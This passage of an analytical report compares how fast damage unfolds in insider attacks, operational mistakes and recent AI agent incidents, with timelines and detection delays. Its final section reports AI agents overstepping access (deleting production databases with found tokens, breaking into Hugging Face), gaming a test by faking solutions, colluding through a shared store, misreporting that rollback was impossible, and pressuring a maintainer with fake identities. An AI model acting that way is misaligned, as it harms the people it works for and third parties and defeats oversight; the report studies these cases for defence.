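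The response took so long because the engineers could not lock Boden out. The system accepted any device with the right radio, program and station number, and he could change his number as fast as they could block it. Stopping him required finding his car in a district of more than 1,100 square kilometres.

On 23 April he disabled the alarms at four pumping stations between about 7:30 and 9 p.m. Police stopped his car at around 10 p.m. and found the equipment, with the small computer still set to the address the intruder had used that evening. Abrams and Weiss write in their overview that an officer pulled him over by coincidence for a traffic violation, but later in the same study they report that he was already under suspicion and surveillance. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the council had told the police he was near the radio repeater stations. Tripcony, who puts the last attack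 at 6:30 in the morning, recalls private investigators waiting in cars along the road to Brisbane. The details conflict, but in all the fuller accounts people were looking for him, so the stop was probably not a coincidence.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its trading system for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, explained how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

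The system at fault was a router, a program that took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending orders after filling the customer's order.

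In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a check.

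When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on an old function, Power Peg. The structure was very close to that of a logic bomb, with the flag as trigger and Power Peg as payload, except that nobody had intended any harm. Power Peg had sat unused for nine years, much longer than any of the bombs from Omega to Fannie Mae.

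Power Peg handled 212 customer orders. The router turned these into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

### What Knight's staff could see

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began reacting to some early orders by e-mailing a group of employees the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30 and the damage began. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they came in. The wording may not have helped, since a message that an abandoned function is disabled sounds harmless. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if its monitoring had included these e-mails.

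As soon as the market opened, senior employees saw that something was wrong. Shares were piling up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Several kinds of trade ended up there, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so employees had to know it already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, and when trading was heavy it fell behind and showed wrong numbers.

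Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but those servers still had Power Peg, so the flag now switched it on there too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost immediately and spent the 45 minutes responding to it. If the loss had built up at a steady rate and Knight had cut the connection after Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds, it would have lost about $94 million. Speed made every minute of hesitation extremely expensive, but staff hesitated because they were trying to understand the fault before they switched anything off.

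Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Atlassian: 883 sites in 23 minutes

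Atlassian sells software that companies use to plan projects and share documents. Each customer has a site that holds its products and data. In April 2022 Atlassian tried to remove an outdated app from the sites that still had it, but removed the sites themselves by mistake (Atlassian, 2022).

One team asked another to run the deletion but gave it the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion tool accepted both kinds and deleted whichever app or site an identifier belonged to, without asking for confirmation.

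Atlassian had more safeguards than Knight, but none caught this mistake. Colleagues reviewed the script's commands but not the list of identifiers. A test in a separate environment couldn't reveal the problem because the identifiers didn't exist there. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 real sites, and it worked correctly because someone had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding.

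The script also ran in the wrong mode. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer, who wrote that the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. Permanent deletion was meant for cases where the law or other rules require it.

| Tuesday 5 April 2022 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:38 | The script starts deleting sites, one after another |
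| 07:46 | A customer reports a problem |
| 08:01 | The script finishes, with 883 sites deleted |
| 08:17 | Atlassian declares a major incident |
| 08:53 | Staff confirm that the script is the cause |

The script deleted a site about every 1.6 seconds. It had deleted roughly 300 when the first customer complained, and stopping it then would have saved nearly 600 more. But Atlassian could tell from the complaint only that one customer had a problem. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the sites had been deleted through a normal procedure, without a technical failure.

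The deletion also made it harder for customers to report the outage. The support form required a valid site address, which most of the affected customers no longer had. Atlassian had also lost many of their contact details along with the sites. This interference was accidental, but it resembled the alert blocking that Makwana had planned for his script at Fannie Mae.

Some of the 775 affected customers waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore a single site, but it had no method for restoring hundreds at once. Each backup also held the data of many customers, most of them unaffected, so engineers had to extract the deleted parts. At first they created a new site for each lost one, which took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. Restoring everyone this way would have taken three weeks. On 9 April they proposed restoring the old records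 with their original identifiers instead. This cut the work to just over 30 steps and about 12 hours per site, and they used it to restore 771 of the 883 sites.

Within 23 minutes it was too late to prevent the outage, but the data could still be recovered because the backups survived. Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data.

In a later update, Atlassian (2022) described a new safeguard, a 14-day delay between a request to delete a site and the deletion itself. Users can't open the site during that time, so they notice quickly, and an administrator can have it restored. Atlassian's staff needed 75 minutes to find the cause in April, so two weeks would give them ample time to catch a similar mistake, even if they reacted no faster.

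### Speed and intent

| | Maroochy Shire | Knight Capital | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | hostile | mistake | mistake |
| What set the pace | a person in a car | an order router | a script |
| First harmful command to last | up to 95 days | about 45 minutes | 23 minutes |
| First sign | unusual faults from late January | e-mails 89 minutes before the market opened | a customer's complaint after 8 minutes |
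| When staff found the cause | 10 days before the main spill | not published | 52 minutes after the last deletion |

The mistakes at Knight and Atlassian show that automation can leave people no time to intervene, even without malice or AI. The Maroochy attacker worked by hand, which left weeks to intervene, though the council and its contractor didn't manage to use that time. The logic bomb at UBS PaineWebber was both hostile and automated, and it left no more time than the two mistakes did.

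Intent still mattered, mainly because saboteurs made the damage harder to detect and repair. Boden changed his station number when Yager blocked him, and Lloyd took Omega's backup tapes before his bomb went off. At Atlassian, nobody hid anything. The script's list included every deleted site, the backups were intact, and the people who had run the script could explain what they had done. A saboteur with the same script could not have deleted the sites any faster, but would have had good reason to destroy the backups first.

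Three cases chosen for their contrast can't show how often any of this happens. Knight and Atlassian are well documented because their damage was so large, and a mistake that someone halts after two minutes rarely leads to a regulator's order or a public review. The cases also differ in much more than speed and intent. Sewage takes time to build up behind a stopped pump, so the council might still have had hours to react if a program had switched off all 142 stations at once. When there is only one database to delete, even a person doing it by hand leaves no time to react.

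None of the cases here is a slow mistake, the remaining combination, although it is probably the most common of all. Maroochy's engineers spent weeks believing they were dealing with one.

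## 2023 to 2025: two insider attacks recorded to the minute

Public records of insider attacks usually give little more than a date, but court documents in two recent American cases give times to the minute. Those times make it possible to work out how long each phase lasted and when someone could have intervened. In November 2023 Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, locked his colleagues out of the company's network and demanded a ransom. In February 2025 Muneeb Akhter, whose employer had just dismissed him and his twin brother Sohaib, deleted about 96 US government databases.

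Most of the exact times come from charging documents, which set out what investigators or prosecutors believe happened. Rhyne and Muneeb Akhter have since pleaded guilty, and a jury has convicted Sohaib, but a plea or verdict doesn't establish that every detail of the timeline is right.

### Daniel Rhyne: sixteen days of preparation

The FBI agent Timothy Lee set out the evidence against Rhyne in a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Lee, 2024), which refers to the company only as "Victim-1". Rhyne was the company's specialist in hosting virtual machines.

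On 9 November 2023 he entered the headquarters at 6:55 a.m. and logged in to his laptop three minutes later. At 7:38 the laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for a domain administrator account. A Windows domain is a group of computers and user accounts that a company manages centrally, and a server called the domain controller checks each login. Anyone who controls a domain administrator account can change settings for the whole group.

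The same day, an unauthorised virtual machine appeared on the network. Its user logged in to the administrator account on the domain controller many times over the next two weeks. The hidden machine acted as a second computer inside the company, so these connections led back to it and not directly to Rhyne's laptop.

On 15 November, someone using Rhyne's laptop searched the web for how to change passwords with typed commands. A week later, the user of the hidden machine looked up how to delete an account, shut down a computer remotely and clear Windows logs. These are basic tasks for a Windows administrator. Rhyne may have known virtual machines well but seldom managed user accounts, though experienced administrators also look up exact commands.

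| Date and time (Eastern) | Event, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | The hidden virtual machine appears on the network |
| 15 November | Its user puts a password-changing tool on the domain controller |
| 22 November | Its user searches the web for basic commands |
| Saturday 25 November, 7:48 a.m. | A remote session to the administrator account begins |
| 8:12 a.m. | The account starts creating about 16 scheduled tasks |
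| 9:45 a.m. | The session ends |
| 4:00 p.m. | Password-reset notices start to reach the network administrators |
| 4:44 p.m. | Employees receive the ransom email |
| 2 December | The ransom is due |
| 3 December | The first server shutdowns are due |

Rhyne's scheduled tasks were logic bombs in their simplest form. He needed no special software, because the scheduler is part of Windows and the password-changing tool comes from a common set of administrator tools.

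### What happened at four o'clock

Six of the tasks were scheduled for 25 November, starting at 4:00 p.m. Together they were meant to delete 13 domain administrator accounts and change the passwords of 301 ordinary users and of the domain administrator account Rhyne was using. They were also meant to change the passwords of local administrator accounts, which have rights on individual machines, on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations.

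The tasks aimed at the central accounts worked. Network administrators received notices about hundreds of password changes, and soon afterwards found that all the other domain administrator accounts were gone. The evidence for the individual machines is weaker. Lee writes that the changes "would impact" them, which describes the intended effect, and doesn't report how many machines' passwords changed. It was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, so many office workstations were probably off, and a command sent over the network can't change the password of a machine that is off. The figure of 3,284 is best read as the number of machines targeted.

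How long the six tasks took is also unknown. At one machine per second, the workstation task would have taken 55 minutes. At the same rate, changing the 301 central accounts would have taken about five minutes, but it probably took less because the domain controller could change them without contacting hundreds of other computers.

The company noticed the attack almost as soon as it began, so the detection delay $D$ was close to zero. But the people who received the notices were losing the accounts they needed to respond, which lengthened the response delay $R$. Makwana had planned something similar at Fannie Mae.

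As at Eaton, an administrator who regained control could undo the lockout, and could also replace the deleted accounts. According to the ransom email, all the company's backups were gone, but none of the tasks Lee lists would have deleted a backup.

### Did the December shutdowns take place?

The email threatened to shut down 40 random servers a day for ten days unless the company paid 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000. Six of the 16 tasks were set for 25 November, leaving about ten, which would fit one for each day. But 40 servers a day for ten days makes 400 shutdowns, more than the 254 servers whose passwords Rhyne had targeted, and Lee writes only of "dozens" of servers. Rhyne either counted some servers more than once or threatened more than he had scheduled.

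It remains unclear whether anyone stopped these shutdowns. Lee, writing more than eight months later, describes what the tasks would have done "if executed", but applies the same phrase to the tasks that evidently did run. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty* (2026) describes a threat to "continue shutting down" servers, which could mean that some had already gone down or just be loose wording. None of the official accounts reports a shutdown on or after 3 December.

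The company probably removed the tasks in time. It knew from the ransom email what was coming, and it had more than seven days before 3 December. That should have been long enough to regain control of the domain controller, and an administrator who then opened the list of scheduled tasks would have seen them. Even if the company had paid the ransom, the tasks would still have run unless somebody deleted them.

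The defenders had this week because the attack was an extortion attempt. An extortionist has to announce the damage in advance and leave the victim time to pay. Duronio, who was betting on a fall in the share price, had good reason not to warn UBS PaineWebber.

### What Rhyne admitted

Rhyne used one password, "TheFr0zenCrew!", in separate parts of his plan, which made them easy to connect. It opened the hidden virtual machine from 9 November, the tasks set it as the password for the 301 users, and it was the password for the email address that sent the ransom demand. Investigators also linked Rhyne to the hidden machine because his laptop and user account had connected to it. Web browsing on the laptop stopped whenever someone was browsing on the hidden machine. Security cameras and door records showed him arriving at the headquarters minutes before the laptop logged in.

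The FBI arrested him in Missouri on 27 August 2024 on three charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Arrested for Attempted Data Extortion* (2024). On 1 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two of them, extortion and intentional damage to a protected computer. The plea did not include the third, wire fraud, which carried the longest maximum sentence.

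The Justice Department's summary of the plea covers the unauthorised remote sessions, the scheduled tasks and the ransom email, but not the web searches, the hidden virtual machine or the counts of accounts and computers. Those details rest on Lee's sworn statement and were never tested at trial. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that a judge had sentenced Rhyne to 32 months in prison.

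The best chance to catch him came before he created any task. From 10 to 25 November, the hidden virtual machine was the only computer that opened remote desktop sessions to that administrator account, one of the company's most powerful. An alert for remote desktop sessions from unfamiliar computers would have gone off on the first day and caused no false alarms for this account in the whole period. Few warning signs in other cases were as clear.

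### The Akhter brothers: two dismissals and one closed account

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a software contractor in Washington. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies the contractor as Opexus. The company served more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. Many of the databases held records of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for government documents.

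Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015 and gone to prison, Muneeb for three years and three months and Sohaib for two years. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, learned of their criminal records and warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were insider threats. Opexus decided to dismiss both in an online meeting on Tuesday 18 February 2025.

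What followed appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), a revised set of charges from January 2026.

| 18 February 2025 | Event, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| about 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to reach the network and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database and deletes it |
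| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool about clearing database server logs |
| 5:14 p.m. | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb promises to clean up |
| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks the AI tool about clearing Windows logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | End of the deletions, about 96 databases in all |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

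Opexus had also shut off Sohaib's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to reach the network from outside. These measures stopped him. The company evidently knew how to close an account the moment it fired someone, yet it left his brother's open. Fannie Mae had made a similar mistake when it let Makwana keep his access until the evening, but Opexus had an explicit warning about both men.

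The indictment paraphrases Muneeb as telling his brother that he was "still connected". If he had stayed connected since his last work session, Opexus would also have had to end that connection, as with the software engineer in the Secret Service study.

Disabling an account had set off the damage at Eaton, but nothing suggests that the Akhters had planted a similar trigger. Closing both accounts just before the meeting would have been safer. The brothers might have guessed what was coming, but they could no longer have used those accounts to reach the servers.

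### During the meeting or after it?

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the attack for Opexus and described a somewhat different sequence. Claims Journal reports that, while still in the dismissal meeting, Muneeb deleted a database of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025), on DataBreaches.net, relays a fuller account from Bloomberg News, which had seen Mandiant's report. In that account, he deleted 33 more databases before the meeting ended.

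The two versions may be compatible. The brothers could have lost their jobs at 4:50 and stayed on the call while Muneeb deleted databases. If the call was still open at 5:14, that might also explain how prosecutors could quote what the brothers said to each other then. Mandiant's total of 34 databases is harder to reconcile with 96, unless it covers only those deleted during the call.

The Justice Department has also given two different lengths of time. The indictment puts the deletions within 56 minutes, but *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the department's announcement of Sohaib's conviction in May 2026, refers to "several hours". The longer figure may include the copying of files and other activity that evening, which continued until at least 11:16 p.m. The 56-minute figure is the better basis for a calculation because the indictment gives separate times for each step.

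### One database every 35 seconds

At that length, the average pace was

$$\frac{56 \times 60 \text{ s}}{96} = 35 \text{ s per database}.$$

A script deleting one database per second would have finished in 96 seconds, before Muneeb reached the Homeland Security database at 4:58. A person could delete one every 35 seconds by hand, because a single command can remove a database of any size. If he treated every database like the first, he would have needed at least two commands for each, one to shut other users out and one to delete it. That is about 190 commands in 56 minutes, which is tedious but possible, particularly for someone who pastes the same lines and changes only the name.

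He may have blocked other users because he had to disconnect them before deleting the database, rather than to keep out people who could have saved it. Database software commonly doesn't allow a database to be deleted while someone is connected to it.

The indictment describes commands but doesn't mention a script for the deletions. It does allege that Muneeb wrote scripts to try stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website, so he could probably have automated the deletions. The average of 35 seconds doesn't show whether the deletions were evenly spaced. He might have deleted a few databases by hand, stopped to ask about logs, and then removed dozens at once with a prepared list.

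Mandiant's account strengthens this possibility. At the average pace, deleting 34 databases during the meeting would have taken him about 20 minutes, and the call would have lasted until roughly 5:16. If the call ended at 5:00, he deleted one every seven seconds, which looks much more like a script or a pasted batch of commands. The exact time of each deletion would probably show which happened, but the indictment gives it for only two of the 96.

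The available evidence suggests that a person issuing powerful commands is the more likely explanation. The pace and the interruptions are both consistent with someone working at a keyboard. If the correct duration were "several hours", manual work would be even more likely, since three hours would mean nearly two minutes per database.

Either way, there was time to save most of the data after the attack had begun. If someone at Opexus had noticed the first deletion at 4:56 and cut Muneeb's connection 9 minutes and 10 seconds later, as in Schwartau's example, Muneeb would have deleted only 16 of the 96 databases, assuming an even pace. The time Opexus noticed the deletions is not public. The copying at 6:22 doesn't show that he was still connected then, because the files were already on his laptop.

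### Two questions to an AI tool

Muneeb asked the AI tool two questions, both about hiding what he had done. At 4:59 he asked how to clear database server logs after deleting databases, and at 5:44 he asked how to clear the logs on an older version of Windows Server. The indictment doesn't name the tool or give its answers.

According to the prosecutors, the brothers used the tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed, but the quoted questions suggest only that Muneeb didn't know how to remove the evidence. By 4:59 he had already deleted at least two databases, so he knew how to do that without asking. He apparently hadn't found out beforehand how to remove the evidence, which suggests that he had planned little of this part. The indictment alleges that the brothers did delete event logs, but it is unclear whether they relied on the tool's answers.

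Rhyne had a similar gap in his knowledge in 2023 and filled it with a search engine. He looked up his commands three to ten days before the attack, whereas Muneeb asked an AI tool during his. An AI tool can give an answer specific to the situation within seconds, so an unprepared attacker can do some of the preparation during the attack. A search engine might have worked almost as well for Muneeb, and two questions are too few to measure the difference.

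As far as the indictment shows, the tool had no access to Opexus's servers and Muneeb had to enter every command himself, so the tool didn't speed up the deletions. His timestamped questions also gave prosecutors evidence of intent.

### Plea, verdict and missing data

A grand jury indicted both brothers on 13 November 2025, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced their arrest in December. Prosecutors allege that three days after the dismissal, someone working with the brothers reinstalled the operating systems on both work laptops to destroy evidence.

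Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud was a separate scheme, in which he used stolen passwords to get into people's email, airline and hotel accounts. The computer fraud counts were probably the two in the indictment that charge him alone, for destroying the Homeland Security database and for taking files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work. If so, his plea directly covers one of the 96 deleted databases, and the account of the other 95 deletions rests on other evidence.

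Two days later he asked to represent himself and keep his lawyer only on standby, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026) recounted in a 1 May opinion. The next day, prosecutors asked the court about using the statement of facts from his plea agreement as evidence at a later trial. They may have expected him to try to withdraw his plea, but the case page still listed the plea on 10 July.

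On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. The password charge concerns events on 1 February 2025, 17 days before the dismissal. Muneeb had asked for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database. Somebody then used it to get into that person's email. The brothers were therefore misusing their access while still employed, and checking who read stored passwords might have exposed them before the meeting.

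The Justice Department repeated the figure of about 96 databases in its announcement after the verdict. It drew on trial evidence, so the figure has more support than it had in the indictment. The announcement does not include the minute-by-minute times.

The department also did not say how many databases Opexus restored. Atlassian's recovery showed that deleted data can be restored, so the 96 deletions may not all have been permanent. The loss depends on whether backups existed, how old they were and whether Muneeb could reach them. Opexus told Axios that it had learned a great deal and strengthened its security.

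Neither brother appears to have been sentenced by early December 2026. The department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December without naming the brother. It doesn't list Sohaib's original date of 9 September, which was still two months away at the time of the update, so the court had probably postponed his hearing. The December hearing may be for Muneeb, Sohaib or both.

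### Nearly eight hours against six minutes

| | Daniel Rhyne | Muneeb Akhter |
|---|---|---|
| Known preparation | 16 days | none for the deletions |
| Time before the first damage | 7 h 48 min after he began creating the tasks | 6 min after dismissal |
| What set the pace | scheduled tasks | probably a person entering commands |
| Execution | not published | about 56 min |
| Main damage | deleted and locked accounts | deleted databases |
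| When he looked up commands | days before | during the attack |

Rhyne's attack was the more automated of the two, yet it gave his employer far more time before any damage. The employer could have used that time only by checking the domain controller's scheduled tasks. A check every midnight would have missed all six tasks that ran on 25 November, because Rhyne created them that morning and they started the same afternoon. Hourly checks would have given the employer several chances to find them. Closing Rhyne's own user account at noon would probably have changed nothing, since the tasks were already on the domain controller.

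The Opexus attack used no code planted in advance, so a search of the servers at 4:49 would have found nothing harmful. Opexus could have stopped the attack by closing one more account, or by ending Muneeb's connection if he had left it open. Six minutes is little time for a company to notice a problem and understand it, but Opexus had chosen the time of the meeting and could have closed both accounts before it began.

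## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that did damage with the access they were given

Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool for advice while he was deleting databases, but he had to enter every command himself. In several cases since July 2025, an AI agent sent the commands. Agents aren't insiders, because they are neither employees nor contractors, but they often work with an insider's passwords and keys, and usually nobody approves each step. The agents in these cases did damage while working on tasks that people had given them, and none had a grievance or a financial motive.

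### Replit: a freeze without a lock

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software businesses, was building a web app with the AI agent of Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

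The app and its database ran on Replit, according to a news report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent needed to change the database to build the app, and it evidently kept that ability during the freeze. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, like Fannie Mae's ban on Rajendrasinh Makwana sending out scripts.

Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. None of these accounts includes how long the deletion took or how soon he noticed it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July, but Lemkin posted about it that day, so the deletion may have happened slightly earlier.

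The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

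PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an AI agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April 2026.

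The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent's credentials didn't match, and it then found in an unrelated file an access token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used this token to delete a volume, or virtual disk, that held the production data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this.

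Some of these details come from the agent, which is a weak source. Crane asked it to explain itself and received what he calls a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model will produce such an explanation on request, whether or not the explanation matches what led to the command.

The agent needed only one request to Railway, so the nine seconds were the time Railway's system took to delete the volume. A person who sent the same request by hand would have lost the data just as quickly. Schwartau's defender, who needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds to react, would have been about 60 times too slow. The only chance to step in was between the credential error and the request, and none of the accounts gives the length of that interval.

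Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), which misdates the deletion by a day, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post. Crane wrote that post the day after the deletion, so PocketOS probably spent most of the 30 hours waiting for someone who could restore the data. Presumably Railway still had a copy that the token didn't give access to. A delay before permanent deletion, like the one Atlassian introduced after its own mistake in 2022, would have protected the data however fast the agent acted.

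### 1,200 agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged.

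The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store and found they could leave messages there. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

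| Date and time (UTC) | Event, according to METR |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store and are already using it to exchange messages |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI investigates, replaces the store and restarts its tests |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| 9 July, about 8:00 | An agent becomes interested in a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the others for login details |
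| 10 July, about 9:40 | Another agent finds working login details exposed on the internet |
| 11 July, about 4:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to hand over files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 1:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The attackers were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could make a faked solution look genuine.

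These agents went far beyond the access OpenAI had given them, which let them install software but not read other companies' files. At Hugging Face they were outsiders with stolen login details. They obtained private database records and code and shared them on the board, but METR doesn't describe any mass deletion. OpenAI has reported that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period METR studied. This later compromise is closer to an insider attack, because the agents were working inside the organisation they harmed.

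Preparation took about 45 hours, from the first request for login details to the first stolen files. Execution lasted between 43 and 67 hours, depending on when on 13 July Hugging Face closed the access. METR reconstructed many of the times from the agents' records, so they are approximate. METR doesn't say when either company first noticed the attack, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope.

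The first sign came 15 days before the first files left Hugging Face, when agents were already exchanging messages through the store. OpenAI investigated the outage within a day and wiped the old messages when it replaced the store. But it gave new agents the same kind of test and another shared store, and some of them were communicating within 20 hours of the restart.

Most of the attack ended before Hugging Face cut off access. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Nothing in its account shows that anyone shut them down to stop the attack.

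### The UK test: found after days, stopped within an hour

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

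Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Most were part of one long attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The agent submitted the code and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

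The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so the agent had not broken out of its test environment. The institute also had not specifically told agents to leave real people alone. The agent exceeded the scope of its task more than its technical permissions, like an administrator who uses a legitimate root account to plant a logic bomb.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The response delay $R$ was at most an hour, but the detection delay $D$ may have been more than three days because nobody was watching the agents live. If the maintainer had accepted the code on the first day, stopping the agent on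 the fourth would not have prevented its release.

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described extensive work on monitoring and isolation since the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This makes an agent's written reasoning harder to use as evidence than Akhter's questions to his AI tool. An investigator can read the agent's stated reason for thinking its action was harmless, but that reason may be a poor guide to what the agent would have done if it had thought the action was harmful.

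### A false tip, 81 days unnoticed

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects tips, and the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information.

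The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received “false homicide tip”*. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out. Anthropic therefore told the police within about 19 days of finding out.

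Sending a form is quick, although Anthropic hasn't said how long this one took. It went unnoticed because nothing stopped working. The PocketOS incident left customers without a reservations system, but this one only added a message to a tip database. The site also marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which probably prevented any harm but also meant that no detective saw the message and asked who had sent it.

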